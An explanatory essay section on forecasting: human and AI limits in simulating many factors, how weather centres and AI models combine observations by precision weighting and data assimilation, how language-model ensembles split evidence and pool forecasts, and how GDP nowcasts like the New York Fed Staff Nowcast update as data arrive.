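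Gary Klein estimates that people's mental simulations are limited to three causal factors and six steps, and he suspects working memory is the reason. Three well-chosen factors can still be enough for a useful forecast. Klein describes a professor who used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to forecast, fairly accurately, Poland's move from socialism to a market economy. The professor expected unemployment to climb from under 1% to perhaps 10%, but it rose more slowly, probably because the government closed fewer unproductive plants than it had said it would. Less expert forecasters named only two factors and did not run a mental simulation.

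These limits apply to an unaided mind, and a spreadsheet can track more than three factors. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence points to a limit that is harder to get around, the slow rate at which people communicate. In 2016 he estimated that the brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second and that people communicate at about 100 bits a second, a ratio of 10¹³. For an ordinary computer of the time, the ratio was about 10. The figure for the brain is very rough, but even a large error would leave an enormous gap. Most of what a person works out never reaches her colleagues, a loss that computers can avoid by sending each other everything they have computed.

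### Would larger simulations predict better?

Sotala argues that, because people have limits like these, AI could predict much better than they can. An AI with more working memory could simulate many more causes at once, and because the simulation would be explicit, the AI could correct the parts that failed. For example, it could have added a variable for the government's caution to the Polish forecast. An AI could also follow several lines of research in parallel, with a main process combining the results. It could find patterns that no person would think to look for, such as the link between men's sexual orientation and liking a Facebook page about waking up confused from naps.

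Sotala's main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project. At the end of the first year, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.25 on the project's two-term scale, against 0.37 for other participants. They were also more accurate 300 days before an event than the others were at 100 days. Rounding their probabilities to the nearest 5% made them less accurate, which suggests that their fine distinctions contained real information. Forecasters in teams had Brier scores 0.05 to 0.10 lower than those working alone in the first year, and 0.02 to 0.08 lower in the second. He thinks parallel streams in an AI could gain more, because human teammates each had to read much of the same material and could share it only by writing.

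The comparison across horizons is good evidence that most people's forecasting error is well above the floor. On the same questions, a forecaster 100 days before the event has at least as much public information as one 300 days before it, so her floor is no higher. If she still scores worse, she must be wasting information. Sotala also cites Tetlock's claim that the best participants beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. If that is right, the participants' better processing more than made up for having less data. To beat these superforecasters, an AI would have to exploit the gap between their error and the floor, but neither comparison shows how large that gap is.

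The evidence for larger simulations is much weaker. Sotala notes that superforecasters often split only a few hours a day among many questions, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than other people. He concludes that a few extra factors can improve accuracy a lot. But the same facts are also consistent with the number of factors mattering little, and superforecasters being better at choosing or weighing them.

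Adding factors also uses up data. Suppose the strike forecaster has 1,000 past cases and sorts them by yes/no factors, estimating a separate rate for every combination. If the factors turn out to be irrelevant, so that every true rate is still 10%, they only add error:

| Yes/no factors | Combinations | Cases in each | Added to expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.00009 |
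| 3 | 8 | 125 | 0.0007 |
| 6 | 64 | about 16 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 | about 0.09 |

Factors that matter would lower the floor, but she would have to accept this drawback to find out which ones do. Assuming that each factor acts separately would reduce the drawback, if the assumption is true. Computer models with thousands of variables work where a tested theory supplies most of the relationships, as physics does for the atmosphere, but nobody has such a theory of strikes or wars.

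Feedback could correct a large simulation, but it is scarce on political questions. Sotala himself cites a 1992 survey by the psychologist James Shanteau, which lists weather forecasters among the professions that perform well and intelligence analysts among those that perform badly. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right, while analysts get a different problem each time and may never find out. A machine answering political questions would also have few known outcomes to learn from.

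Sotala's argument for parallel research has held up better. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's system interpreted Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The author still considers AI judgement generally worse than human judgement, but has come to think judgement matters less. People often rely on it because a proper analysis would take too long. The estimate is the impression of one person with a stake in the technology, but it fits the arithmetic on reading speed.

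Parallel streams are still not as good as a team of different people. Copies of one model share the same training, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. They can add information by reading different documents, but ten copies that read the same meeting minutes may all misjudge them in the same way.

### What AI forecasters still lose

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In the standard design, the model compares every piece of the text with every other, so doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. When the material doesn't fit, or would take too much computation, the system has to select from it or summarise it.

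Subagents routinely lose information because each reads many pages and passes on a short report, which is all the main process sees. If a subagent reads the Fed's October minutes and reports that "most officials favoured holding", it has left out the fact that both dissenters wanted a rise. The main process can't recover that fact by reasoning over the report. A summary is safe only if it is a sufficient statistic for the question, meaning that it keeps all the relevant information in the source, and the subagent may not know enough about the question to judge that. Letting the main process read the original page solves this but takes more time and money.

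AI forecasters can't always read web pages that people can, according to the newsletter Telling the Future, so they can miss information available to anyone with an ordinary laptop. Pages that rely on JavaScript, a language for programs that run inside the browser, are a particular obstacle. This should be fairly easy to fix, according to the newsletter. Other flaws look harder to fix. The systems sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much, or miss connections that other forecasters would make, as people also do.

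Reading more sources also creates more chances for error. If a system had a 1% chance of misreading each of 212 sources, independently, it would misread at least one of them 88% of the time. Most of these errors would do no harm because the forecast wouldn't depend on the misread source, but one wrong date in the document that settles the question could ruin the forecast.

Cost limits how often a system can update its forecasts. FutureSearch's answer cost $8, which is little for one important question and much less than a week of an analyst's time. At the same price, updating 1,000 questions every day for a year would cost about $2.9 million. The operator has to decide which questions are worth updating, much as the owner of the flood sensors had to decide when to buy a second reading.

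## How different kinds of data are combined

The flood sensors in the earlier examples gave only yes-or-no readings. Most instruments measure a quantity, such as temperature, and some are more accurate than others. A forecaster who combines their readings has to decide how much weight to give each one.

### Weighting by precision

Suppose a weather model's last forecast put the temperature two kilometres above an airport at 12°C, and a balloon now measures 15°C there. The forecast's errors have a variance (average squared error) of 4, so it is typically off by about 2°C. The balloon's errors have a variance of 1. If neither estimate is biased and their errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average gives each estimate a weight proportional to its precision, which is 1 divided by its error variance. The precisions here are 0.25 and 1, so the best estimate is

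(0.25 × 12 + 1 × 15) / (0.25 + 1) = 14.4°C.

To check this, we can give the forecast a weight of w and the balloon a weight of 1 − w. The average then has an error variance of 4w² + (1 − w)², which is smallest, at 0.8, when w is 0.2. Precisions of independent estimates add up, so the combined error variance is 1/(0.25 + 1), which is also 0.8. This weighted average is more accurate than the balloon alone, even though the forecast is much less accurate than the balloon. But a plain average would have an error variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the balloon alone.

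### Why variety beats volume

The precisions of different sources add up only if their errors are independent. Ten news sites that rewrite the same agency report will all repeat its mistakes, so reading all ten won't reveal them.

Suppose n sources each have an error variance of s, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of s and n(n − 1) covariances of rs, so the average has a variance of

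s(r + (1 − r)/n).

More sources shrink only the second term. The first, rs, is the error they all share, and it stays the same however many there are. With s = 1 and r = 0.5, the numbers are:

| Sources | Error variance of the best combination |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 correlated | 0.55 |
| 1,000 correlated | 0.5005 |
| 10 correlated and 1 independent | 0.355 |
| 10 correlated and 1 independent but three times as noisy | 0.465 |

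One independent source therefore helps far more than 990 extra sources of the old kind, even if its error variance is three times theirs. The decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler calculated in 1985 that an unlimited number of correlated sources is worth only 1/r independent ones, which is two in this example.

The forecaster also has to know which sources share errors. To get the variance of 0.355, she must treat the ten correlated sources as a single estimate and give the independent source 35% of the weight. If she weights all eleven equally, the independent source gets 9% and the variance rises to 0.463.

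### Data assimilation

Weather forecasting has the most complete working system for combining different kinds of data. A step called data assimilation merges new observations with a model's last forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere.

*FuXiWeather2* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains that the instruments have different strengths. Weather balloons measure temperature, humidity and wind directly, but mostly over land and at two fixed times a day. Satellites also cover the oceans, but their sounders record microwave or infrared radiation, so temperature and humidity have to be inferred. The sounders are also often less sensitive near the ground. Other satellites measure how the atmosphere bends navigation signals, a method called radio occultation, which has almost no bias at middle and upper levels. Land stations, ships and buoys cover the surface, and aircraft report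 temperature and wind along their routes. Because these instruments tend to go wrong for different reasons, adding a new kind can help in the same way as the independent source in the table.

At most large forecast centres, the cycle repeats every six hours. It starts with the "background", which is the previous forecast for the present time. Software removes implausible readings and corrects known biases. It then calculates what each instrument would read if the background were correct. For a balloon this only takes interpolation between grid points, but for a satellite it means computing the radiation that the whole column of air would send upwards. The difference between the actual and the calculated reading shows how to correct the background:

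new state = background + K × (actual reading − calculated reading).

For a single temperature, K is the background's error variance divided by the sum of both error variances, so in the airport example it is 4/5. The two values differ by 3°C, so the correction is 2.4°C and the new state is 14.4°C, as before. In a full system, K also depends on how errors at different places and in different variables are correlated. A balloon reading over one town can therefore correct the temperature over the next town, and the wind as well.

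The new state is called the analysis. The next forecast starts from it and becomes the background for the next cycle. This is the robot's belief update from earlier, applied to the whole atmosphere, except that a centre usually carries forward a best estimate and some measure of its uncertainty instead of a probability for every possible state.

Assimilation takes a lot of computing because leading centres search for the state that best fits both the background and the readings, which means running the forecast model many times. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) reports that assimilation takes about 40% of the computing in the daily operations of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose forecasts are the usual benchmark. The computing is worthwhile because forecast errors roughly double every day at first, so halving the error in the starting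 state would keep forecasts useful for about a day longer. This growth in errors is also one reason detailed forecasts lose their value after about two weeks.

### Forecasting straight from observations

Neural networks such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather can now match or beat physics-based models at the forecasting step, using far less computing. But most of them start from an analysis produced by a conventional forecasting centre. They were also trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, made by running data assimilation on old observations. "End-to-end" systems start directly from the observations instead.

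HealDA replaces only the assimilation step, and a separate network then makes the forecast. Each type of sensor has its own encoder, a small network that converts each reading, along with its position, time and viewing angle, into a common numerical form. The system places the encoded readings on a shared global grid, and a larger network estimates the state of the atmosphere from them. This network learns from past cases how far to rely on each sensor, so nobody has to specify K. HealDA takes in about 10 million readings from a 24-hour window and produces an analysis in under a second on one graphics chip. ECMWF needs about an hour on some 1,800 computing nodes to produce the analyses that start its ensemble, a set of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states.

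Other systems handle the mixture of data differently. Aardvark Weather (Allen and colleagues, 2025) has an encoder that estimates the current state, a processor that moves it forward in time, and a decoder that produces forecasts for individual weather stations. GraphDOP, from ECMWF, predicts future instrument readings directly, without producing a conventional analysis. *OCELOT* (Gholoubi, McLaren and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea at the US weather agency NOAA, with a separate encoder and decoder for each instrument. *Huracan* (Ni, Weyn and colleagues, 2025) first puts all the readings on one grid, then produces ensembles of both analyses and forecasts. FuXiWeather2 keeps the conventional cycle but uses one network for assimilation and another for the forecast that becomes the next background.

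*Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ObsCast, a regional forecasting system that uses no output from physics-based models, even in training. Its first network learns to estimate conditions at weather stations from satellite images, radar and nearby readings. It then makes the same estimate for places without a station, producing complete maps of past weather. A second network learns to predict those maps.

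| System | Observations used | Learned from ERA5? | Reported accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aardvark Weather | Satellites, stations, ships, balloons | Yes | Matches ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast only at the longest horizons |
| GraphDOP | Many kinds of satellite and direct readings | No | Useful mainly at shorter horizons |
| Huracan | Microwave and infrared sounders, satellite images, radio occultation, stations, balloons | Yes | As good as ECMWF's ensemble (within 2%) or better in 80.2% of comparisons |
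| HealDA | Microwave sounders, radio occultation, satellite winds, balloons, aircraft, buoys | Yes | Less than 24 hours behind ECMWF's ensemble |
| FuXiWeather2 | Microwave and infrared sounders, radio occultation, stations, balloons, ships, buoys | Yes, and from direct readings | Better than ECMWF's single forecast on 91% of measures |
| ObsCast | Satellites, radar, stations, balloons | No | Better than ECMWF's single forecast near the ground, up to 18 hours ahead |
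| OCELOT | Microwave sounders, satellite images, sea-surface radar, aircraft, balloons, surface readings | No | 12-hour temperature error of 3.64°C, against 2.83°C for the main US global model |

Some of these systems deliberately discard data. The satellite instrument IASI measures infrared radiation in 8,461 channels, but many of them respond to the same layers of air. FuXiWeather2 uses only 38, chosen by selecting 108 informative temperature and humidity channels, thinning out those that peaked at similar heights, and adding a few to fill gaps. Overlapping channels, like the thousand correlated sources in the earlier table, largely repeat each other, so dropping most of them reduces accuracy only slightly and saves a lot of computing.

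### What the scores are worth

The percentages in the table come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Huracan's figure uses the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature by summing it over every possible threshold. Ni and colleagues scored Huracan against its own analysis, or estimate of the actual weather, and ECMWF's ensemble against ECMWF's. Gupta and colleagues show that this practice can improve a system's apparent accuracy by as much as a day if its analysis is blurrier, as Huracan's is. They have a rival system and took Huracan's scores from published charts, but their objection is sound. Huracan may be nearly as good as its developers claim, and scoring both systems against the same analysis would settle the matter. The test also puts Huracan at a disadvantage in one way, because ECMWF's starting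 states include observations from up to three hours after the nominal start.

FuXiWeather2's 91% also needs caution because some of its lead could come from smoothing. A network trained to minimise its error many steps ahead tends to smooth its forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes, and the last stage of FuXiWeather2's training covers up to 20 steps. Smoothing lowers the average error without adding information, which gives the network an edge over a single sharp forecast like ECMWF's.

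A better test of FuXiWeather2 used commercial radio-occultation data that no system in the comparison had used. Below about nine kilometres, its analysis fitted those data better than ECMWF's did. Higher up, its analysis fitted other observations less well than ECMWF's did. Xu and colleagues think this may be because FuXiWeather2 takes in fewer upper-air observations, such as winds estimated from cloud movement.

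Gupta and colleagues compare several systems by their errors in predicting the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly half its value at sea level, which shows where the large weather systems are. Five days ahead, the typical errors, converted to metres, are about 46 for Aardvark, 33 for HealDA and 29 for the average of ECMWF's ensemble. The test years and grids differ, and Aardvark's figure comes from a chart, so only the large gap between Aardvark and the other two is meaningful. For surface temperature one day ahead, HealDA scores slightly better than ECMWF's ensemble (0.39 against 0.41).

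### What holds the systems back

HealDA's main problem is the error in its estimate of the starting state. Gupta and colleagues ran the same forecasting network twice, once from HealDA's analysis and once from ERA5. Errors grew at nearly the same rate in both runs, but the forecasts from HealDA were as inaccurate as if they had started 12 to 18 hours earlier. For upper-level winds and pressure patterns, HealDA's starting error is 50% to 100% larger than ECMWF's. If errors double daily, that should be equivalent to starting 14 to 24 hours earlier, which fits the 12 to 24 hours they found across several forecasting networks.

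The starting state is hard to learn because there are few examples. Twenty years of records contain only 7,300 days, and each day shows one global weather pattern. HealDA fits the largest patterns much better in years it trained on than in a new year. Huracan also did far better in 2017, a training year, than in 2024, its test year. Forecasting six hours ahead is easier to learn because weather systems influence only a limited area in that time, so each day provides many nearly separate examples. Gupta and colleagues think more training data is the best remedy. They also tried giving HealDA a background forecast, but this improved its starting states by only about 10%.

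Models trained on ERA5 also learn its errors. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, point out that even end-to-end systems depend on observational products with physical modelling built into them, so AI forecasts would get worse if that modelling did. They also warn that AI weather models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes, because the training data contains nothing like those events.

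ObsCast shows that a system can forecast well without ERA5, at least over a short range. Across the United States, it had lower errors than three physics-based models for temperature, wind and humidity near the ground, except that the main US short-range model did slightly better on temperature at weather stations more than 14 hours ahead. ObsCast's lead shrinks further ahead, and its errors are especially large along the Canadian border, because it has no continuous information about the air arriving from outside its area.

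OCELOT also avoids ERA5, but it covers the whole globe and is further behind. Three hours ahead, repeating a station's last temperature reading gives an error of 2.51°C, smaller than the error of either OCELOT (3.23°C) or the US global model (2.75°C). By 12 hours, OCELOT is more accurate than repeating the last reading, with an error of 3.64°C compared with 6.66°C.

### Observation error and model error

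A forecast centre that wants to improve needs to know whether its errors come mainly from the observations or from the model. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, tried to separate these two sources of error in Aardvark. The original system gives one forecast with no measure of uncertainty, so they added randomness in two places. They put noise in the encoder to represent uncertainty about the current state of the atmosphere, and randomly switched off parts of the network in the processor to represent uncertainty about how the weather develops.

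The experiment used seven sampled starting states, with seven forecasts run from each. Differences between the group averages come mostly from the starting states, while differences within a group come from the processor. After a correction for the small number of runs, the two variances add up to the total. Averaging all 49 forecasts reduced Aardvark's error by 11%, but the new version's score was still 71% worse than that of ECMWF's ensemble one day ahead and 9–17% worse at ten days.

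By this measure, uncertainty about the starting state makes up 13% of the total variance after one day and 4% after ten. If so, better observations would do little to reduce forecast uncertainty. That is hard to reconcile with HealDA, where the starting state accounts for most of the shortfall. It also conflicts with Ni and colleagues' claim that most forecast uncertainty comes from the starting state.

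The low share of 4% is probably misleading and may reflect the network more than the weather. At the start of the forecast, Aardvark's seven states differ by only 60% as much as they should given their actual errors, so the method already underestimates the uncertainty from observations. Beucler and colleagues also note that in networks trained on products like ERA5, small differences in the starting state may not grow as they would in the real atmosphere.

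Almeida and colleagues checked their method by withholding one type of observation at a time, which meteorologists call an observing-system experiment. Without IASI, the variance they attribute to observations rose by 66–84% over the first four days, while the variance they attribute to the processor changed by at most about 10%. This suggests that the encoder's noise reflects what the sensors provide. The total variance hardly changed, because the observation part was small to begin with. Withholding the balloon data changed each of these variances by only about 1%.

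Those figures describe the system's uncertainty, not its accuracy. Sensor failures in HealDA's 2022 test data give some evidence about accuracy. When microwave sounders were missing for weeks at a time, the errors in most parts of the analysis rose by about 5–10%, with larger swings in the pressure patterns. A conventional system would probably lose less accuracy, since its background still contains information from before the failure.

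A withholding experiment measures what a sensor adds to the others, so the loss depends on which other sensors remain and can be small even when the sensor is accurate. In the earlier example with ten correlated sources and one independent one, all equally accurate, removing one of the ten raises the error variance from 0.355 to 0.357. Removing the independent source raises it to 0.55.

The result also depends on how well the system uses the sensor. Aardvark falls furthest behind ECMWF on pressure patterns, which conventional systems estimate partly from balloon data. Balloons may be worth much more than 1% to a system that uses them well.

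### Splitting evidence among language models

News reports and official documents have no known error variances, so nobody can calculate the right weights for them. Shared errors are still a problem, as when copies of one language model all misjudge the same meeting minutes.

In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving the copies different documents would help. They used 375 yes/no questions from Polymarket, each with up to 30 documents collected in advance. Three copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, all received the half of the documents that best matched the question, and the system divided the rest among them. Each copy made a forecast and explained it, read the others' forecasts and reasons, and then made a final forecast. The system averaged the final forecasts, giving more weight to probabilities further from 50%.

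Their argument for splitting rests on a simple model. If a share ρ of the evidence is common to all the copies, and shared and private evidence produce equally large errors, the correlation between two copies' errors is

ρ² / (ρ² + (1 − ρ)²).

If every copy reads all the documents, the correlation between their errors is 1 and averaging their forecasts doesn't reduce the error. If half the evidence is shared, the correlation is 0.5, so by the earlier formula the average of three forecasts has two-thirds of the error variance of a single forecast. The model doesn't account for the possibility that a copy with fewer documents may forecast worse. It also assumes that private documents lead to independent errors, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely when the documents all concern the same question.

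| Arrangement | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| One model, simple prompt | 0.201 |
| Three copies read everything and discuss | 0.193 |
| Evidence split, no discussion | 0.206 |
| Evidence split, copies exchange only probabilities | 0.211 |
| Evidence split, copies also exchange reasons | 0.178 |
| The same with one more round of discussion | 0.196 |

Splitting the evidence helped only when the copies gave written reasons for their forecasts. The other copies can't tell from a probability of 80% which document led to it, but a written reason gives them some of the document's content. The extra round of discussion made the forecasts worse, which Li and colleagues attribute to the copies drifting towards a consensus once they had no new evidence to share.

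A perfect reasoner with all 30 documents would do at least as well as any group that divides them, so any benefit from dividing them must come from how real models process what they read. One possible reason is that discussion preserves more disagreement when each copy has its own evidence. Discussion removed at least 90% of the variance between copies that had all read everything, but only 73% when the system split the evidence by relevance.

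The benefit of splitting the evidence is less certain than the table suggests. The full system with GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.189 over three runs, so the 0.178 result was better than usual, and the average is close to the 0.193 for copies that read everything. There is better evidence that discussion helps after the split. Across repeated runs, discussion improved the score from 0.208 to 0.189 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 0.184 to 0.163 for DeepSeek-V3.2, but by only 0.005 for the weaker Llama-4-Scout.

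### Pooling weaker models

Another way to get variety is to combine different models. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested whether two weaker language models could together match a stronger one. They took past forecasts by 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench, a public test that collects forecasts before the outcomes are known. They sorted the forecasters into 16 overlapping groups whose members had all answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. In each group they excluded the most accurate forecaster and paired up the rest, for a total of 1,121 pairs. They combined each pair's probabilities in a weighted sum, learning the weights on half of the questions and testing the sum on the other half.

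In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair did as well as the strongest forecaster or better. Some of these pairs could have won by luck, because Peng and colleagues identified them from the test results and a typical group had dozens of pairs. The share of all pairs that matched the strongest forecaster, only 28.1%, is a better guide for someone who has to choose a pair in advance. Far more pairs, 95.7%, did at least as well as both of their own members.

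The weights made a large difference. With a plain average, only 6.2% of pairs matched the strongest forecaster. In about a third of the pairs, the plain average did worse than the better member, as it did with the balloon and the forecast.

Pooling worked especially well on financial questions, but the forecasts it had to beat there were poor. The strongest forecasters had Brier scores between 0.210 and 0.247, little better than always answering 50%. On political questions they scored between 0.075 and 0.111, and pooling succeeded less often.

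Adding models beyond two brought little further benefit. With two models, some pool matched the strongest forecaster in 11 groups, compared with 12 groups for three models and 11 for four or five. The correlated-sources formula predicts this levelling off if the models share many of their errors. Peng and colleagues cite other recent work that found that the leading models' forecasts are highly correlated, so adding a somewhat weaker but less similar model to a pool can help more than adding another leading model.

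## How fresh data changes a forecast

A forecaster can only use data that have arrived, and many important figures arrive late. The US government publishes its first estimate of a quarter's economic growth about four weeks after the quarter ends. How much such a delay harms a forecast depends mainly on how far ahead the forecaster is predicting.

### Delay and horizon

Suppose each day's value in a series is 0.9 times the previous day's value plus random noise with a variance of 1. A forecaster who knows today's value can predict tomorrow's with an error variance of 1, because she lacks only tomorrow's noise. If her latest value is yesterday's, she also lacks today's noise. Nine-tenths of that noise carries over into tomorrow, which adds 0.9² = 0.81 to her error variance. For a forecast h days ahead, the same one-day delay adds 0.81ʰ.

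| Horizon (steps) | Error variance with today's value | Error variance with yesterday's value | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.81 | 81% |
| 2 | 1.81 | 2.47 | 36% |
| 5 | 3.43 | 3.78 | 10% |
| 10 | 4.62 | 4.74 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 5.19 | 5.20 | 0.3% |

Ignoring the data and always forecasting the long-run average gives an error variance of 5.26, so even today's value barely improves a forecast 20 steps ahead.

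The figures also depend on how long shocks last. With a multiplier of 0.2 instead of 0.9, today's value is little help in predicting tomorrow's, so a one-step delay adds only 4% to the error variance at horizon 1. With a multiplier of 1, shocks never fade, and the same delay doubles the error variance at horizon 1 and adds 10% at horizon 10.

### How a nowcast fills the gaps

A nowcast estimates the present state of something whose official figure has not come out yet. The usual example is gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes GDP every quarter, but related figures come out more often. Share prices change daily, new claims for unemployment benefit come out weekly, and most other series are monthly. The monthly series also have different delays, so April's job figures appear in early May, while January's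 consumer spending appears at the end of February and January's imports a week later. As a result, the table of recent data has many gaps on any given day.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has published a model called the Staff Nowcast since 2016, with a break from September 2021 to September 2023. It was still updating the model in August 2026, according to the New York Fed's *Applied Macroeconomics & Econometrics Center (AMEC)* page. Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, describe the current version. It uses 35 series, all monthly or quarterly, and incorporates each week's releases on Friday. Leaving out a slow-moving trend in growth, its main equation is

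y = µ + Λf + e.

y lists the values of all the series in a given month, and µ lists their averages. The hidden factors f are a few movements that drive many series at once, such as a general upswing. Λ sets how strongly each series responds to each factor, and e is the part specific to each series. A second equation describes how the factors carry over from one month to the next. Statisticians call the two equations together a state-space model, and it works like the robot's belief update. When a series has no figure yet, the model skips it in the update and fills the gap with a prediction based on the factors.

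Suppose the model has one factor, which it first estimates at 0 with a variance of 1. A business survey measures the factor with an error variance of 1, and consumer spending measures it with an error variance of 0.5. The survey comes out first, at 1. The estimate of the factor rises to 0.5, its variance falls to 0.5, and the model predicts that spending will also be 0.5. Spending then comes out at 0.2. The surprise is −0.3 and its weight is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, so the estimate falls by 0.15 to 0.35.

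Spending was above average, but it lowered the estimate because the survey had led the model to predict even higher spending. If the spending figure had come out first, its weight would have been 0.67 and it would have raised the estimate from 0 to 0.13. The final estimate is 0.35 in either order.

The full nowcast changes from week to week in the same way:

change = sum of (weight × surprise) + effect of revised data + effect of re-estimating the model.

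The New York Fed's *Nowcasting Report* (2019) gives an example from an earlier version of the model. The model predicted that retail sales would grow by 0.469% in January 2019, but the government reported 0.211%, a shortfall of 0.258 percentage points. The weight was 0.198, so the release lowered the nowcast of GDP growth by 0.198 × 0.258, or about 0.05 percentage points. (GDP growth rates here are annualised, meaning they show how much GDP would grow in a year at that pace.) The nowcast changes this little in most weeks. In one week of September 2025, the effects of two manufacturing surveys roughly cancelled out, retail sales had a small positive effect, and the nowcast rose from 2.08% to 2.10%, according to investingLive's *New York Fed GDP Nowcast edges higher to 2.1%* (2025).

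### Which data help, and when

Quarterly growth compares the average level of three months with the average of the three months before. O'Keeffe and Petrova (2025), in *Component-Based Dynamic Factor Nowcast Model*, use a standard approximation that builds it from monthly growth rates. For the first quarter of 2025, it is

⅓ November + ⅔ December + January + ⅔ February + ⅓ March.

Growth in January counts three times as much as growth in March because it raises the level of all three months of the quarter, while growth in March raises only March's level. When January's spending figure came out on 28 February 2025, the months published by then carried two-thirds of the total weight.

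O'Keeffe and Petrova use this in a new model that nowcasts the main components of GDP separately and adds them up. Its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) for growth in consumer spending falls from 2.3 percentage points 22 weeks before the official figure to 1.3 the day before. For exports, it falls from 8.9 to 4.8. The errors for investment and government spending hardly fall, because the model's data on them arrive only once a quarter.

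Business and consumer surveys are useful mainly because they come out early. Their weights in the forecast are large early in the quarter but fall to nearly zero by the end, once figures on actual spending and production are available.

Data that arrives quickly doesn't always improve a forecast. O'Keeffe and Petrova tried adding stock returns, several bond yields and mortgage rates, all of which arrive quickly, but found that these series added more noise than signal.

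### How accurate nowcasts have been

Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed what the current Staff Nowcast would have produced in past quarters, using the data available each week. Converted to typical errors, their results against the BEA's first estimate of GDP growth are:

| Time before the first official estimate | 2006–2019 | Late 2020 to early 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two months | 1.5 points | 2.8 points |
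| One month | 1.2 points | 2.5 points |
| One day | 1.1 points | 2.8 points |

Before the pandemic, each new month of data made the nowcast more accurate. In the later period, the last month of data made it slightly less accurate, although ten quarters are too few to conclude much.

Almuzara and colleagues' quarterly figures allow a rough comparison with very simple forecasts, which their paper doesn't make. From the first quarter of 2021 to the first quarter of 2023, the model's final nowcasts had a typical error of 2.9 percentage points. Forecasting 2% growth every time would have given an error of 3.1 points, and repeating the previous quarter's growth would have given 3.8. So in those nine quarters, the model, which uses 35 data series, was only slightly more accurate than a constant forecast. A single quarter, in which the model nowcast 4.1% growth and the economy shrank by 1.4%, accounts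 for 39% of its total squared error.

The reconstruction may also overstate the model's accuracy, because its designers added a special factor for the pandemic after seeing the pandemic's effect on the data. Even so, the nowcast for the second quarter of 2020 fell to −143.1% when April's job losses came out, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog. That figure is impossible, since an economy can't shrink by more than 100%. The final nowcast was −36.6%, against a first official estimate of −32.9%. The band meant to contain the true figure with 68% probability was only 2.8 points wide, so the official estimate fell well outside it.

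Professional forecasters have done better than the Staff Nowcast. In O'Keeffe and Petrova's test on 2006–2024, which left out three extreme quarters, their component model's typical error was about 15% lower than the Staff Nowcast's. The model was roughly as accurate as two well-known panels of professionals, the Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip. It was more accurate than GDPNow, the Atlanta Fed's model, until about six weeks before the official estimate, when GDPNow became more accurate. The professionals can see the same data releases and the published nowcasts, so their record isn't evidence that people would do as well without models.

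The first quarter of 2025 shows how much a nowcast depends on its model's weights. US imports jumped in January, probably because companies were stocking up before new tariffs. GDP counts only domestic production, so its formula subtracts imports, and the component model did the same. January's import figures alone lowered its nowcast by 2.01 percentage points. The Staff Nowcast usually treats import growth as a sign of a busy economy and gives it a small positive weight. On 18 April, the component model's nowcast was −3.16% and the Staff Nowcast was 2.58%.

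The BEA's first estimate was −0.3%, so each model missed by about 2.9 points, one too high and the other too low. Their average would have been almost exactly right, partly by luck. Imported goods that companies store also raise inventories, which offsets the subtraction of imports from GDP, but the quarter's full inventory figures came out only with the GDP estimate. O'Keeffe and Petrova calculated before the release that removing the import surprises would put their nowcast at −0.79%, much closer to the result. To make that correction at the time, a forecaster had to know why companies were importing so much, which the data didn't show.

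GDPNow's final error for that quarter was its largest since 2020, according to *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times* (Higgins, 2025). A surge in imports of gold bars, which the BEA leaves out of GDP, caused part of the error. A version of the model that corrected for gold did better, but its error was still unusually large.

Nowcasts have remained unreliable since then. *GDP Forecasts for 2025Q4* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2026) reports that the New York Fed's nowcast and the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists both substantially underestimated growth in the middle quarters of 2025. *Nowcasts of GDP Diverge* (Econbrowser, 2026) reports that in May 2026, GDPNow's estimate of growth in private domestic demand was 3.1%, while the Survey of Professional Forecasters implied 2.1%.

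### When the official figures change

The BEA revises its first estimate of GDP as more complete data come in. For the last quarter of 2008, during the financial crisis, it first reported that GDP had shrunk at a rate of 3.8%, then revised the rate to 6.3% in its third estimate. A policymaker who trusted the first figure would have badly underestimated the recession.

Revisions also affect how accurate a nowcast appears. In 2006–2019, the Staff Nowcast's final average squared error was 1.3 against the first estimate and 2.1 against the third. Revisions of 0.9 points would account for roughly all of the 0.8 difference if they were unrelated to the nowcast's errors.

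Forecasts also change when earlier figures are revised. Such revisions caused about a tenth of the Staff Nowcast's movement between 2014 and 2019. A fair backtest, or test on past events, therefore needs "vintages", which are copies of each series as it stood on each date. Today's corrected figures would give the model information that nobody had at the time.

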